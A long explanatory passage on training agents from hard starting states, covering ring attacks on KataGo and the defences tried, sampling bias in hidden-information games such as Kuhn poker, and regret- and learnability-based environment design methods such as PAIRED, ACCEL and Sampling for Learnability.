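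Tseng and colleagues found that the final defender from the nine-round defence was 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from. At 4,096 visits, it won 34% of ordinary games against that network, though it was still far stronger than any human.

This 16-point drop is within the 22-point limit that the mixture formula gives for an 18% share. But the games against attackers may not be the main cause, because Tseng and colleagues also simplified the rest of the training. They left out handicap games and several of KataGo's methods for varying its games, and they used only one set of rules. The defender also searched with 300 visits per move, while KataGo's main training run used at least 1,500 for its full searches. Training another copy the same way but without the attacker would show how much of the drop came from these changes.

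The evidence that hard starts can improve ordinary play is better when the positions come up in real games. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program without KataGo's custom positions and tested it against the professional Ryan Li. Li opened the first game with the Flying Dagger sequence, gained a large early advantage and won. He agreed to avoid the sequence in the second, and the program won. KataGo once had the same weakness, and adding positions from the sequence to its training eventually fixed it. Two games are weak evidence by themselves, but theory predicts a gain from training on positions that good players often reach.

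KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* was also trained from many different starting positions. Wu said in the Go Magic interview that the program had misjudged many of them. The network is much stronger than KataGo's main networks on 9x9 boards, but it trained for several months on 9x9 games alone, so it is unclear how much the starting positions contributed.

### Why new rings keep working

A shortage of examples explains how the weakness could arise and why adding positions to training defends against particular attacks. More of the usual training does not seem to help. In the program that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch, the weakness to rings appeared early and did not appear to shrink as the program grew stronger.

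But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, since the large ring still worked after KataGo had played tens of thousands of games from other ring positions. KataGo apparently learned to handle many kinds of rings without learning a rule that covers them all. In the nine-round experiment, successive attackers changed the position of the ring and especially the group inside it. The inner group ranged from tiny to large and sometimes contained points that the two sides could capture back and forth. These differences hardly matter to a human, but each new version beat a defender that had learned to handle the previous ones.

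Some of the learning transferred to an attacker the defenders had never faced, the ring attacker from December 2023. They got steadily better against it over the first four rounds, then stopped improving.

Wu's account in the March 2026 Go Magic interview fits these results. He said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all ring positions, because their features can combine in too many ways for any collection of starting positions to cover.

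Wu also described a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings, which are groups that loop back on themselves. A false eye is an enclosed space that looks safe but that the opponent can eventually destroy. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can keep the whole group alive. Wu said people can usually learn this exception from a few examples, while neural networks seem to need examples of most of the variations.

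When the ring attack first became known, a contributor to the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* was more hopeful. They argued that every attack so far had exploited a clearly recognisable concept, such as passing or rings, and suggested that KataGo might learn these one at a time until no obvious ones were left. The network would need to learn each concept only roughly, and search would correct the remaining errors.

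The results only partly support this hope. More search helped against every attack and almost completely stopped some of them. But the large-ring attacker still won more than half its games at 65,536 visits, so KataGo had not fully learned even this one concept after a year and a half of training.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's vulnerability came from its convolutional network. They replaced it with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch through self-play. At 65,536 visits, the program won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 78% of its games to a ring attacker that had trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never played it before.

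A constructed position on an 11x11 board shows how specific the error is. Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer program estimated that White, who owned the ring, had a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. A convolutional network that they trained in a similar way had the same weakness and also lost to the attacker trained against the transformer.

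This rules out convolution as a necessary cause, though architecture may still affect how severe the problem is. Tseng and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (a different Wu) on a network that combines convolution with a transformer. On a set of ring positions, this network was more robust than a similarly sized convolutional network but still misjudged some of them.

KataGo switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026. The new networks are stronger and more efficient. However, the attacks described here all targeted networks from May 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how well the new ones handle rings. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that same month that people can beat top Go programs by playing deliberately absurd moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His description resembles the ring attack.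 The article mentions both AlphaGo, which once beat him, and today's strongest programs, but it gives no version.

With convolution largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. Several other Go programs share the weakness, and all of them learned mainly through self-play. In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spots, so neither side tries to exploit a ring or learns to defend one. Idealised forms of self-play converge to strategies that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops long before that point.

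One possible remedy is population-based training, in which an agent plays against a varied group of opponents instead of only copies of itself. In policy-space response oracles, for example, each new player trains against a mixture of the earlier ones and then joins the group. Both research teams suggest such methods as a defence, but neither tested them in Go, and Wang and colleagues expect them to need more computation.

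In the nine-round experiment, the defender effectively trained against a growing population of attackers because it kept its games from earlier rounds. But each attacker developed from the one before, and all of them used rings. A population might therefore need more variety, with members that start from different networks or are rewarded for finding new kinds of attack. Finding attacks was already the most compute-intensive part of the nine rounds, and a more varied population would probably require even more compute.

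## When part of the state is hidden

A poker program has to infer its opponent's hidden cards from the betting. If training starts in the middle of a hand, the program may learn to expect cards that a real opponent would rarely hold at that point, and its best play against those cards can be wrong in the real game. Go doesn't have this problem because both players can see the whole position.

### What a mid-game start implies about hidden cards

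Kuhn poker is a tiny version of poker with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. If a player bets another chip, the opponent can fold and lose one chip, or call, and then the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other.

Suppose a player holds the queen and faces a bet. If the opponent has the king with probability k, calling earns 2(1 − k) − 2k = 2 − 4k chips on average, while folding earns −1. Calling is therefore better if k is below 3/4.

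If the starting positions come from games between players who bet at random, k is 1/2, so a player holding the queen learns always to call. Against an opponent who bets only with the king, calling loses two chips every time, while folding would lose one. In equilibrium, the opponent bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, which makes calling and folding equally good. The player sees the same thing in all these cases, but the best response depends on how often the opponent bets with each card.

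Sampling the hidden state with the right probabilities is not enough if every training game starts in the middle. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a game in which only Player 1 sees how a coin lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 50 cents on average for heads and loses 50 cents on average for tails. Otherwise, Player 2 guesses the side, winning a dollar from Player 1 if the guess is correct and losing a dollar to Player 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time, which holds Player 1 to an average of zero. If we swap the two selling values, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage is the same.

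Suppose training always begins at the guess, with heads and tails equally likely. These odds are correct if Player 1 keeps the coin equally often with either side, but they make every way of guessing break even, so Player 2 has no reason to learn the 25% rule. If Player 2 settled on always guessing heads, Player 1 could sell heads, keep tails and win 75 cents per game on average. To discourage Player 2 from guessing this way, training has to include Player 1's earlier choice.

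### Adding a long walk to small card games

Lanier and colleagues tested how mid-game starts affect learning in games with hidden information. Their method, Data-Augmented Game Starts, starts a fraction β of training games from randomly chosen states in recorded games. It does not imitate the recorded moves.

They used Kuhn poker and a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which both players secretly choose a card to bid for each prize. These games are easy to explore, so the researchers made every move harder to carry out. To choose a card or place a bet, a player has to walk across a grid to the square for that move. The time limit equals the length of the shortest path, which is 10 steps in one version and 20 in another. A player who wastes a step forfeits the game and receives a larger penalty than for any ordinary loss.

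An untrained agent picks among five actions at each step (four directions and staying put). Its chance of reaching a particular square is at most about 1 in 39,000 for the 10-step walk and 1 in 500 million for the 20-step walk. Training lasted 16 million steps, enough for at most 800,000 of the longer walks, so an agent moving at random would almost certainly never complete one. A recorded state may be just one step from a square, and a random action from there reaches the square a fifth of the time. The agent can learn the last step first and work backwards, as in Kakade and Langford's corridor.

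The walks make the games much longer, but the researchers can still calculate exploitability exactly. Neither player sees the other's position on the grid, so the researchers can compute how often a policy ends up on each square or forfeits. These frequencies give an equivalent strategy for the small card game, and the researchers can calculate the best response to that strategy.

The recorded data came from 1,000 games per environment, in which a scripted player walked perfectly but chose its cards and bets at random. The data therefore included useful positions but did not demonstrate a good strategy.

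Without the walks, agents with β = 0, 0.5 and 1 all reached similarly low exploitability in both games, so the recorded starts did not help. With the walks, agents that used recorded starts did better, and their lead grew with the distance. In 10-step Goofspiel, agents trained only from ordinary starts stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, while those with recorded starts got much lower. In the 20-step version, agents trained only from ordinary starts stayed at about 6.0 and learned essentially nothing. Agents with recorded starts kept improving in both games.

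In Goofspiel, β = 1 did better than β = 0.5. Lanier and colleagues suggest that the agent learned little from games that began at the ordinary start, which made up half of its training games at β = 0.5, because those games usually ended in a forfeit.

For shorter walks, a better learning algorithm can be enough. Self-play in games with hidden information tends to cycle between strategies, so researchers often add a penalty that pulls the policy towards a reference policy. The usual reference picks all actions equally often, including useless ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) instead used a running average of the agent's own network weights. With walks of four or five steps and only ordinary starts, the averaged policy reached an exploitability of 0.032 in Kuhn poker and 0.105 in Goofspiel, compared with 0.044 to 0.055 and 0.43 to 0.68 for agents with the usual reference.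 A random agent completes a given four-step walk up to 1% of the time, so it has some successes to learn from. Lanier and colleagues used both kinds of penalty, and neither made up for the lack of recorded starts on the longest walks.

### A game in which recorded starts change the equilibrium

Recorded starts caused little visible bias in Kuhn poker or Goofspiel, even though the scripted player bet at random, so Lanier and colleagues designed a game where the bias would be large. Player 1 picks A or B, then Player 2 picks A or B without seeing Player 1's choice. The table shows what Player 1 wins from Player 2.

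| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | −1 | 1 |
| Player 1 picks B | 1 | −10 |

Let p be the probability that Player 1 picks A. Player 1 then wins 1 − 2p on average if Player 2 picks A, and 11p − 10 if Player 2 picks B. These are equal when p is 11/13, or about 85%. By the same calculation, Player 2 should also pick A 11/13 of the time. In this equilibrium, Player 1 loses 9/13 of a point per game on average.

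A random player picks A and B equally often, so if a training game begins just after Player 1's move in one of its recorded games, p is effectively 1/2. Player 2 then wins 4.5 points on average by picking B and nothing by picking A. Because Player 2 can't tell these games from ordinary ones, it has to use the same strategy in both, and the injected games push that strategy towards B.

Player 1 can partly make up for this in the games that start normally. Let w be the share of all training games that begin at Player 2's decision. Overall, Player 2 then faces A with probability (1 − w)p + w/2. To bring this back to 11/13, Player 1 has to pick A with probability

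p = (11/13 − w/2) / (1 − w).

This is possible only when w is at most 4/13 (about 31%). Above that, Player 2 always picks B and Player 1 always picks A.

Each recorded game supplies two possible starts, the opening and Player 2's decision, so w is β/2. At β = 1, w is 50%, and Player 1 ends up playing A while Player 2 plays B. In the real game, Player 2 could gain 2 by switching to A, which turns a loss of 1 into a win of 1. Player 1 would gain nothing by switching, so the exploitability, averaged over both players, would be 1. In the experiment, exploitability settled above 0.7, even without any walking. It came close to zero for agents trained only from ordinary starts.

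At β = 0.5, w is 25%, and Player 1 can still compensate by picking A about 96% of the time, which leaves an exploitability of only about 0.12. Similar compensation may explain why the bias was hard to see in Kuhn poker, where a player can respond to an opponent who calls too often by bluffing less.

### Showing the agent how the game began

Lanier and colleagues address this by giving both players a flag as an extra input. The flag is 0 in games from the ordinary start and 1 in games from a recorded state. In the game above, Player 2 can then pick B when the flag is 1 and follow the 11/13 rule when it is 0. The researchers set the flag to 0 for testing.

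They prove that, for any β between 0 and 1, an equilibrium of the flagged training game contains an equilibrium of the original game. A player's choices when the flag is 1 do not affect the results when it is 0, so neither player has a reason to distort its play in ordinary games.

The recorded starts can still speed up learning because the same network plays both flagged and ordinary games. If it learns to walk to the squares in flagged games, it can use that skill in ordinary ones. In a version of the A/B game with 20-step walks added, agents trained only from ordinary starts remained highly exploitable, and agents with β = 1 learned to walk but reached the biased equilibrium. Agents with β = 0.5 and the flag learned to walk and largely avoided the bias.

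The agents with the flag also played half of their games from the ordinary start, which alone would remove most of the bias in this game, according to the calculation above. The flag removes the rest in theory, but the comparison with β = 1 doesn't show how much the flag contributed.

The flag also has drawbacks. Some training games must begin from the ordinary start, even if the agent learns almost nothing from them at first, because otherwise it never learns what to do when the flag is 0. The network also has to learn two strategies, and the proof doesn't guarantee that skills will carry over from one to the other. If the network kept them completely separate, the recorded starts would be useless for ordinary play. In Go, where hidden information isn't a problem, a flag could even be harmful, because a program might learn to defend rings only when the flag is 1.

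Another approach is to give the network the probabilities of the hidden cards as an input. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) did this for a form of poker with two private cards per player. The researchers trained a network to estimate the value of every hand, using 10 million random situations from one of the later betting rounds, each with random probabilities for both players' hands. Because the network learned how the values depend on those probabilities, unrealistic training situations did not have to bias its estimates for realistic ones. The finished program beat professional players over 44,000 hands.

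Training on random situations is inefficient, though. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, compare it to learning Go from randomly placed stones. Their poker program also takes the probabilities as an input, but it collects its training situations from self-play, so they are more likely to be relevant.

### Ice that the driver cannot see

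The same bias can arise without an opponent. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to cope with ice it can't see in advance. If icy roads are more common in training than in reality, the car may learn to drive too slowly in good weather.

The problem was first shown in a simpler task, in which an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one of the two is correct, and the agent can't see which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points, so always choosing it earns 2.1 points on average. The banana is correct 30% of the time but earns 10 points, for an average of 3. The agent should therefore choose the banana. If training made the apple correct 80% of the time, the averages would be 2.4 and 2, and the agent would wrongly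 learn to choose the apple.

Jiang and colleagues trained one agent with a program that favours tasks on which the agent's estimated regret is high. This program kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and the agent trained with it did worst. An agent trained on random tasks with the true odds also did poorly, scoring about 1 point, because it struggled to get through the rooms. The best agent trained on rooms that the program selected, with the correct fruit drawn at the true odds. In this task, it was enough to let the program control what the agent could see, without changing the odds of what was hidden.

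That solution prevents the program from giving a driver extra practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed a method called SAMPLR, which lets the agent visit unusually icy tracks but corrects what it learns there. At every step, the method does the following:

1. It copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator.
2. It redraws the ice in the second simulator, using the real-world odds and what the agent has experienced so far on this track.
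3. It applies the agent's action in the second simulator and trains the agent on the result.
4. The drive itself continues on the original icy track.

In these experiments, about 6% of track tiles have ice on average, but the rate varies between tracks. A driver who has found ice on six of the first ten tiles should expect it on about 27% of the remaining tiles, even if the training program has chosen a track with 60% ice. SAMPLR trains the agent on outcomes that match the 27% estimate. It adapts an idea from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), a method for teaching agents to cooperate in the card game Hanabi. Importance weighting could also correct this kind of bias, but its estimates can be very noisy.

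After training on short tracks, the agents drove on longer ones modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The table shows their average scores over ten training runs, where higher is better.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random tracks | Selected for regret | Selected, with true ice odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
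| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did about as well as the best alternative under realistic conditions and better than every alternative on icier tracks. Training on rare, difficult conditions therefore improved performance there without making the agent too cautious elsewhere.

Biased training doesn't always make an agent too pessimistic, as it does in the example of the timid car. When tracks were selected without correction, agents saw less ice than those trained on random tracks. The program's estimate of regret favoured clear tracks because scores are higher on them and the gap between good and bad driving can be larger.

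SAMPLR requires the true odds of the hidden conditions and a simulator that can load any state. Both were available for the simulated car. In poker, the odds of the hidden cards also depend on the opponent's strategy, which changes throughout training, so a similar correction would need to keep updating those odds.

### When the best policy stays the same

For a single agent, changing the starting states leaves the best decision unchanged if

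P(hidden facts | observations) is the same in training as in ordinary play

for everything the agent might observe in ordinary play. Training also has to include all the situations that can really occur. Jiang and colleagues point out that the condition holds automatically if the agent's observations already determine the hidden facts. In Go, nothing is hidden, so it always holds. The flag works differently, by making observations from ordinary and injected games distinguishable, so that the odds in one kind of game can't affect decisions in the other.

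Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, give a more general test for changes to a training task. A change is safe if knowing about it wouldn't help predict later rewards, given the agent's observations and action. In their example puzzle, an agent pushes a box to a goal, earning 10 points if the box is yellow and losing 10 if it is blue. The box is blue three times out of four.

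Moving the box closer to the goal passes the test, but painting every box yellow fails it because the agent can no longer tell from the colour whether the reward will be positive. Pushing a yellow box then loses 5 points on average, so the agent learns never to push. Li and colleagues let four existing programs generate training tasks for this puzzle, and the agents failed to learn it. When the programs could change the positions but not the colour, the agents learned it faster than agents trained only on the original puzzle.

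In two-player games where both players see the full state, a learning algorithm that normally converges to an equilibrium still does so with restarts, provided that training keeps sampling every ordinary start. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. They used ordinary starts in 30% of episodes and restarted the rest from states where value estimates were changing quickly or were uncertain. In a football simulation with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, this reduced approximate exploitability from 0.83 with ordinary self-play to 0.45.

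The players in these games may move at the same time, but a restart never falls between one player's secret choice and the other's reply. Restarts at that point cause the bias in Lanier and colleagues' A/B game.

Restarting from defeats is especially risky when cards are hidden. Suppose a Kuhn poker agent always calls a bet with the queen. It loses these calls only when the opponent has the king, so if it practises only from those defeats, it will learn to always fold the queen. Opponents can then bluff it with the jack every time. A safer method would choose situations by what both players can see, such as a bet, and then deal the hidden cards with the probabilities implied by the players' current strategies. Some games would still have to start from the beginning, or the problem from the coin game would return.

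An adversary could introduce the same bias if it chose starting positions with knowledge of the hidden cards. The low exploitability scores in Lanier and colleagues' experiments show that varied starts can help agents find strategies that are hard for any opponent to beat, at least in very small games. But their starts came from a scripted demonstration, so the experiments don't test whether starts chosen by an adversary would help more in such games or mainly distort the agents' beliefs.

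## Generating hard tasks by the agent's regret

The hard starting states described so far came from recorded play, the agent's own losses or an attacker's games. A program can also generate new ones, for example by placing the walls, the goal and the agent's first position in a maze. Researchers call this unsupervised environment design, and they call each complete layout a level. A level fixes more than a starting position in Go does, because the walls stay in place for the whole episode. But we can still treat a hard level as a hard starting state if we count the walls as part of the first state.

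Most of these studies train a single agent in mazes, on race tracks or on rough ground. Ordinary performance here means the average result on randomly drawn levels, but many studies instead report results on layouts people designed to be difficult.

### Why making the agent lose is the wrong goal

The simplest generator earns a reward whenever the agent fails. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained one to build mazes, and it learned to put the goal out of reach. An agent that fails no matter what it does can't tell good actions from bad ones, so it learns nothing.

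The same thing happened with a simulated hopping robot when an adversary could twist its joints. The researchers raised the adversary's strength gradually over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there.

A generator can avoid this by maximising regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the agent's own. Suppose it can choose among three tasks.

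| Task | Best possible success rate | Agent's success rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Hard but solvable | 100% | 30% | 0.7 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A generator that maximises the agent's failure rate picks the impossible task, but one that maximises regret picks the hard task, since regret is zero on a task where no agent could do better. If practice raises the agent's success rate on the hard task to 95%, regret there falls to 0.05, and the regret-maximising generator switches to the easy task, where the agent still fails 10% of the time.

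### What minimax regret guarantees

A minimax-regret policy keeps its largest regret over all levels as small as possible:

minimise over policies π the maximum over levels θ of (best return in θ − return of π in θ).

Dennis and colleagues proved that a policy that minimizes its maximum regret succeeds on every solvable level, provided that some policy can do so and that successes are worth clearly more than failures. Suppose every success earns between 90 and 100 points and every failure between 0 and 10. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret of at most 10 on every level. Failing on one solvable level gives a regret of at least 80, so a policy that does this can't have the smallest maximum regret.

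This can lower ordinary performance. In one example, the policy that always succeeds averages 75 points, while several policies that sometimes fail average 80.

The guarantee also applies only once the agent and the generator have reached an equilibrium, so we can conclude little from it about a real training run. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that the usual proof assumes the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, and that the theorem behind it fails when both sides adjust neural network weights. It proposes a modified objective and proves that training on it converges, but only to a point where neither side can gain from a small change.

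### PAIRED

Nobody knows the best possible return in a newly built maze, so a practical method has to estimate regret. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, called the antagonist, on the same levels as the main agent. Both agents try each level several times, and the estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the main agent's average return. The generator is a neural network that places the agent, the goal and the walls one at a time. The generator and the antagonist both receive the estimated regret as reward, and the main agent learns from every level the generator builds.

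If agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the main agent doesn't. The levels therefore get harder only as the main agent improves.

The researchers tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a second difficult maze in 18%. Agents whose generator was rewarded when they failed solved the same mazes in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. All methods did well on two easier tests that changed only the number of walls, although the agents trained against the generator rewarded for their failure were clearly worse on one of them. PAIRED therefore made large gains on difficult mazes, but the experiment gives no evidence of a gain on ordinary ones.

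The method depends heavily on the antagonist. A hard maze that neither agent can solve has an estimated regret of zero, the same as an impossible maze. The generator can also exploit accidental differences between the two agents. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

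### Replaying random levels

A program can also find hard levels without learning to build them, by generating levels at random and returning to the useful ones. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) scored each level by the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates during its latest attempt. Large errors suggest that the agent still has something to learn there, though they don't measure regret. The agent learned from both new and replayed levels.

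The program ranked the levels by score and, in the main experiments, gave each a weight of 1/rank^10. The top level therefore received more than 99% of the draws based on score, until a new attempt changed its score. A tenth of the replays were chosen without regard to score, with preference for levels the agent had not played for a long time. Without these replays the method brought no gain, because scores become outdated as the agent changes.

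The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on new levels from the same generators. Replay raised the average test score by 28% over uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the games. Nobody selected the test levels for difficulty, so the scores measure ordinary performance.

Some of the gain may come from less memorisation of the 200 training levels. But in one family of mazes, agents that replayed 6,000 levels did better on new mazes than agents that sampled uniformly from all four billion levels. Memorisation can't explain that result, although there were only three runs per method.

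The 2021 paper by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues turned this method into one with a minimax-regret guarantee. If a share r of episodes comes from levels with the highest regret and the rest from random levels, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the best possible value by at most

2B(1 − r),

where B is the range of possible returns. With B = 1 and r = 0.5, the bound is 1 and says nothing. With r = 0.95 it is 0.1. The researchers removed the gap altogether by letting the agent learn only from replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels, but only so that the program can score them.

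The robust version also needs a score closer to regret, and the paper offers two. Positive value loss is the average amount by which the agent's results exceed its value estimates, counting only the steps where they do. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the value estimates with the highest return R_max that the agent has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = average over the episode of (R_max − V(s)),

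where V(s) is the value estimate in state s. Agents trained with the robust version did better than those trained with the original on human-designed mazes and on copies of Formula 1 tracks. These tests measure performance on difficult new layouts, so they don't show whether the average result on random levels improved.

### Editing levels that are already hard

Replay can return only to levels that the generator has already produced. If a difficult maze needs 20 walls in particular places, a random generator may never build it. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds editing. Its method, ACCEL, takes levels with high estimated regret, makes small random changes and keeps the new versions that also have high estimated regret. It can build the difficult maze a few walls at a time, as long as the intermediate mazes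 score highly enough to be kept.

ACCEL estimates regret from value errors and, like robust replay, doesn't train the agent on newly generated levels. It needs neither an antagonist nor a trained generator. In a two-dimensional walking task on rough ground, it beat robust replay, PAIRED and random levels.

### Regret estimates that favour solved levels

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found in *No Regrets* (2024) that these scores often fail to identify the levels an agent can learn from. They trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal using distance sensors. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained robot never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's score with the robot's success rate on that level.

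MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, whereas true regret on solvable levels falls as success rises. Positive value loss was weakly related to how much the robot could still learn, but it was so noisy that many fully solved levels also received high scores.

The researchers suspect that the problem lies in the value estimates, which are poor when the robot sees only its surroundings. Suppose the robot gives every maze a value of 0.7, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. MaxMC then gives a score of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 to every maze that the robot has ever solved, whether the robot solves it 30% or 100% of the time. A maze that it has never solved gets 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. The program therefore selects solved mazes over unsolved ones and doesn't distinguish mastered mazes from those that still need practice.

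The levels stored during training were mostly easy for the agents. With MaxMC, agents solved the average stored level 84% of the time under replay and 97% under ACCEL. For at least half the levels, the success rate was close to 100%.

### Practising levels that the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score, which they call learnability:

p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. Chen and Xie's uncertainty weights in Slay the Spire 2 use the same product.

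A simple case shows why it makes sense. If p depends on one parameter x through p = 1/(1 + e^−x), the slope of p is p(1 − p). The same small increase in x therefore raises p most when p is 0.5, about 25 times as much as when p is 0.99. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) notes that many algorithms learn nothing when p is 0 or 1. This happened with the Pac-Man restarts that the agent always won.

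Learnability is 0.09 for the easy task above, 0.21 for the hard one and 0 for the impossible one, so it ranks them in the same order as regret. But a solvable task that the agent has never solved has a regret of 1 and a learnability of 0. Regret is therefore better for finding what the agent cannot yet do, while learnability is better for finding tasks it can practise now.

Their method, Sampling for Learnability, periodically tests the current agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. The agent then trains on these levels, mixed with new random levels in some environments. The stored levels had an average success rate of 59% and an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. Under replay and ACCEL, the average learnability was 0.01 to 0.02.

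To compare the methods, the researchers drew 10,000 random solvable levels and measured each agent's success rate on average and on its worst levels. They identified the worst levels in one set of attempts and measured success on them in another, because otherwise bad luck would make every agent look fragile. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) calculate in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* that if an agent has a 50% chance of solving each level and gets four attempts at each, its worst quarter of levels appears to have a success rate of only 19%.

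In single-robot tasks and simple grid mazes, agents trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on their worst levels than agents trained on random levels, but the average success rates were nearly the same. Fixing failures in a few rare situations hardly changes the average, as with rings in Go.

The method did improve ordinary performance in two harder settings, one with four robots sharing a space and the other a grid world whose rules change from task to task. With four robots, replay and ACCEL did no better than training on random levels, while learnability training did better on both random and hand-designed maps. Each method got the same number of updates in that comparison, but learnability training took 38% longer than ACCEL in one timing, so extra computation may explain part of its lead.

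Testing each agent on its own worst levels resembles testing it with a fresh attack, because the choice of levels depends on the finished agent. But the attack is weak because it only searches 10,000 random layouts. An adversary that edits levels against the finished agent might find much worse ones.

The critique applies more to the estimates of regret than to regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues also trained agents on solvable levels ranked by 1 − p, which is close to true regret, and these agents did as well as those trained on levels ranked by learnability. When the researchers included impossible levels, those levels ranked first and the agents did badly. A generator can therefore use regret directly if it is restricted to solvable levels, but in most settings nobody knows in advance which levels are solvable.

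The p(1 − p) score only works when each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, and estimating p takes many attempts. A level that the agent solves 5% of the time will look unsolvable in 60% of tests with ten attempts. Predicting p instead of measuring it can also mislead. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which trains language models on reasoning questions, notes that a predicted success rate of one half can hide a mixture of very easy and very hard questions. If half of them have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0, a prediction of one half gives them all the maximum score of 0.25, although the model learns nothing from any of them.

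Recent papers use both kinds of score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a regret estimate that identifies difficult levels better, and a generator that gets feedback more often while it builds a level. Together these consistently beat existing methods, especially in large environments.

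### When the agent cannot reduce its regret

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that even with exact regret, learning can stop early because the generator keeps choosing levels on which the agent can't improve.

Suppose two levels look identical to the agent. Each has two doors and allows one try, and the goal is behind the left door in one level and the right door in the other. An agent that knew which level it was in would always succeed, but this agent can at best guess, so its regret is 0.5 in both. Suppose also that the agent solves an ordinary maze 60% of the time but could learn to solve it every time, so its regret there is 0.4.

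The generator always picks the two-door levels, so the agent never practises the maze. The agent's worst-case regret is already as low as possible, so the minimax-regret guarantee holds. But if the maze makes up 90% of ordinary tasks, the missing practice lowers the agent's ordinary performance by 36 percentage points.

The p(1 − p) score doesn't solve this problem, since it is 0.25 for the two-door levels and 0.24 for the maze. Training on many high-scoring levels, rather than only the top one, would at least include the maze.

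Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective that keeps the limit on worst-case regret but also requires sensible play on the remaining levels. In their experiments, an agent trained with their algorithm kept improving after ordinary minimax-regret training had stalled.

Stagnation can also come from the agent's network. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated physics puzzles for two billion steps. In the most complex puzzles, replay kept prioritizing levels that the agents rarely solved. Meanwhile, the networks' weights grew, and their value estimates distinguished less well between good and bad outcomes.

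The researchers limited the size of the weights and changed how the network predicts values, but did not change the rules for choosing levels. This improved results with replay, ACCEL and learnability training, including on new puzzles designed by people. Some failures that seem to result from poorly chosen levels may therefore come from a network that has become worse at learning.

### Choosing the level and the opponent together

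In a two-player game, the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. Suppose an agent races two rivals on two tracks, with these regrets:

| | Rival X | Rival Y |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Track 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Track 2 has the higher average regret of the two tracks, and Rival X has the higher average of the two rivals. A program that chooses the track and the rival separately would therefore pair Track 2 with Rival X, which gives a regret of 0.3, and miss the regret of 0.6 on Track 1.

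*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) scores levels and opponents as pairs. It draws opponents from a population of policies and keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each opponent. The researchers report better results than several strong baselines in competitive two-player games, and they prove a minimax-regret guarantee at equilibrium.

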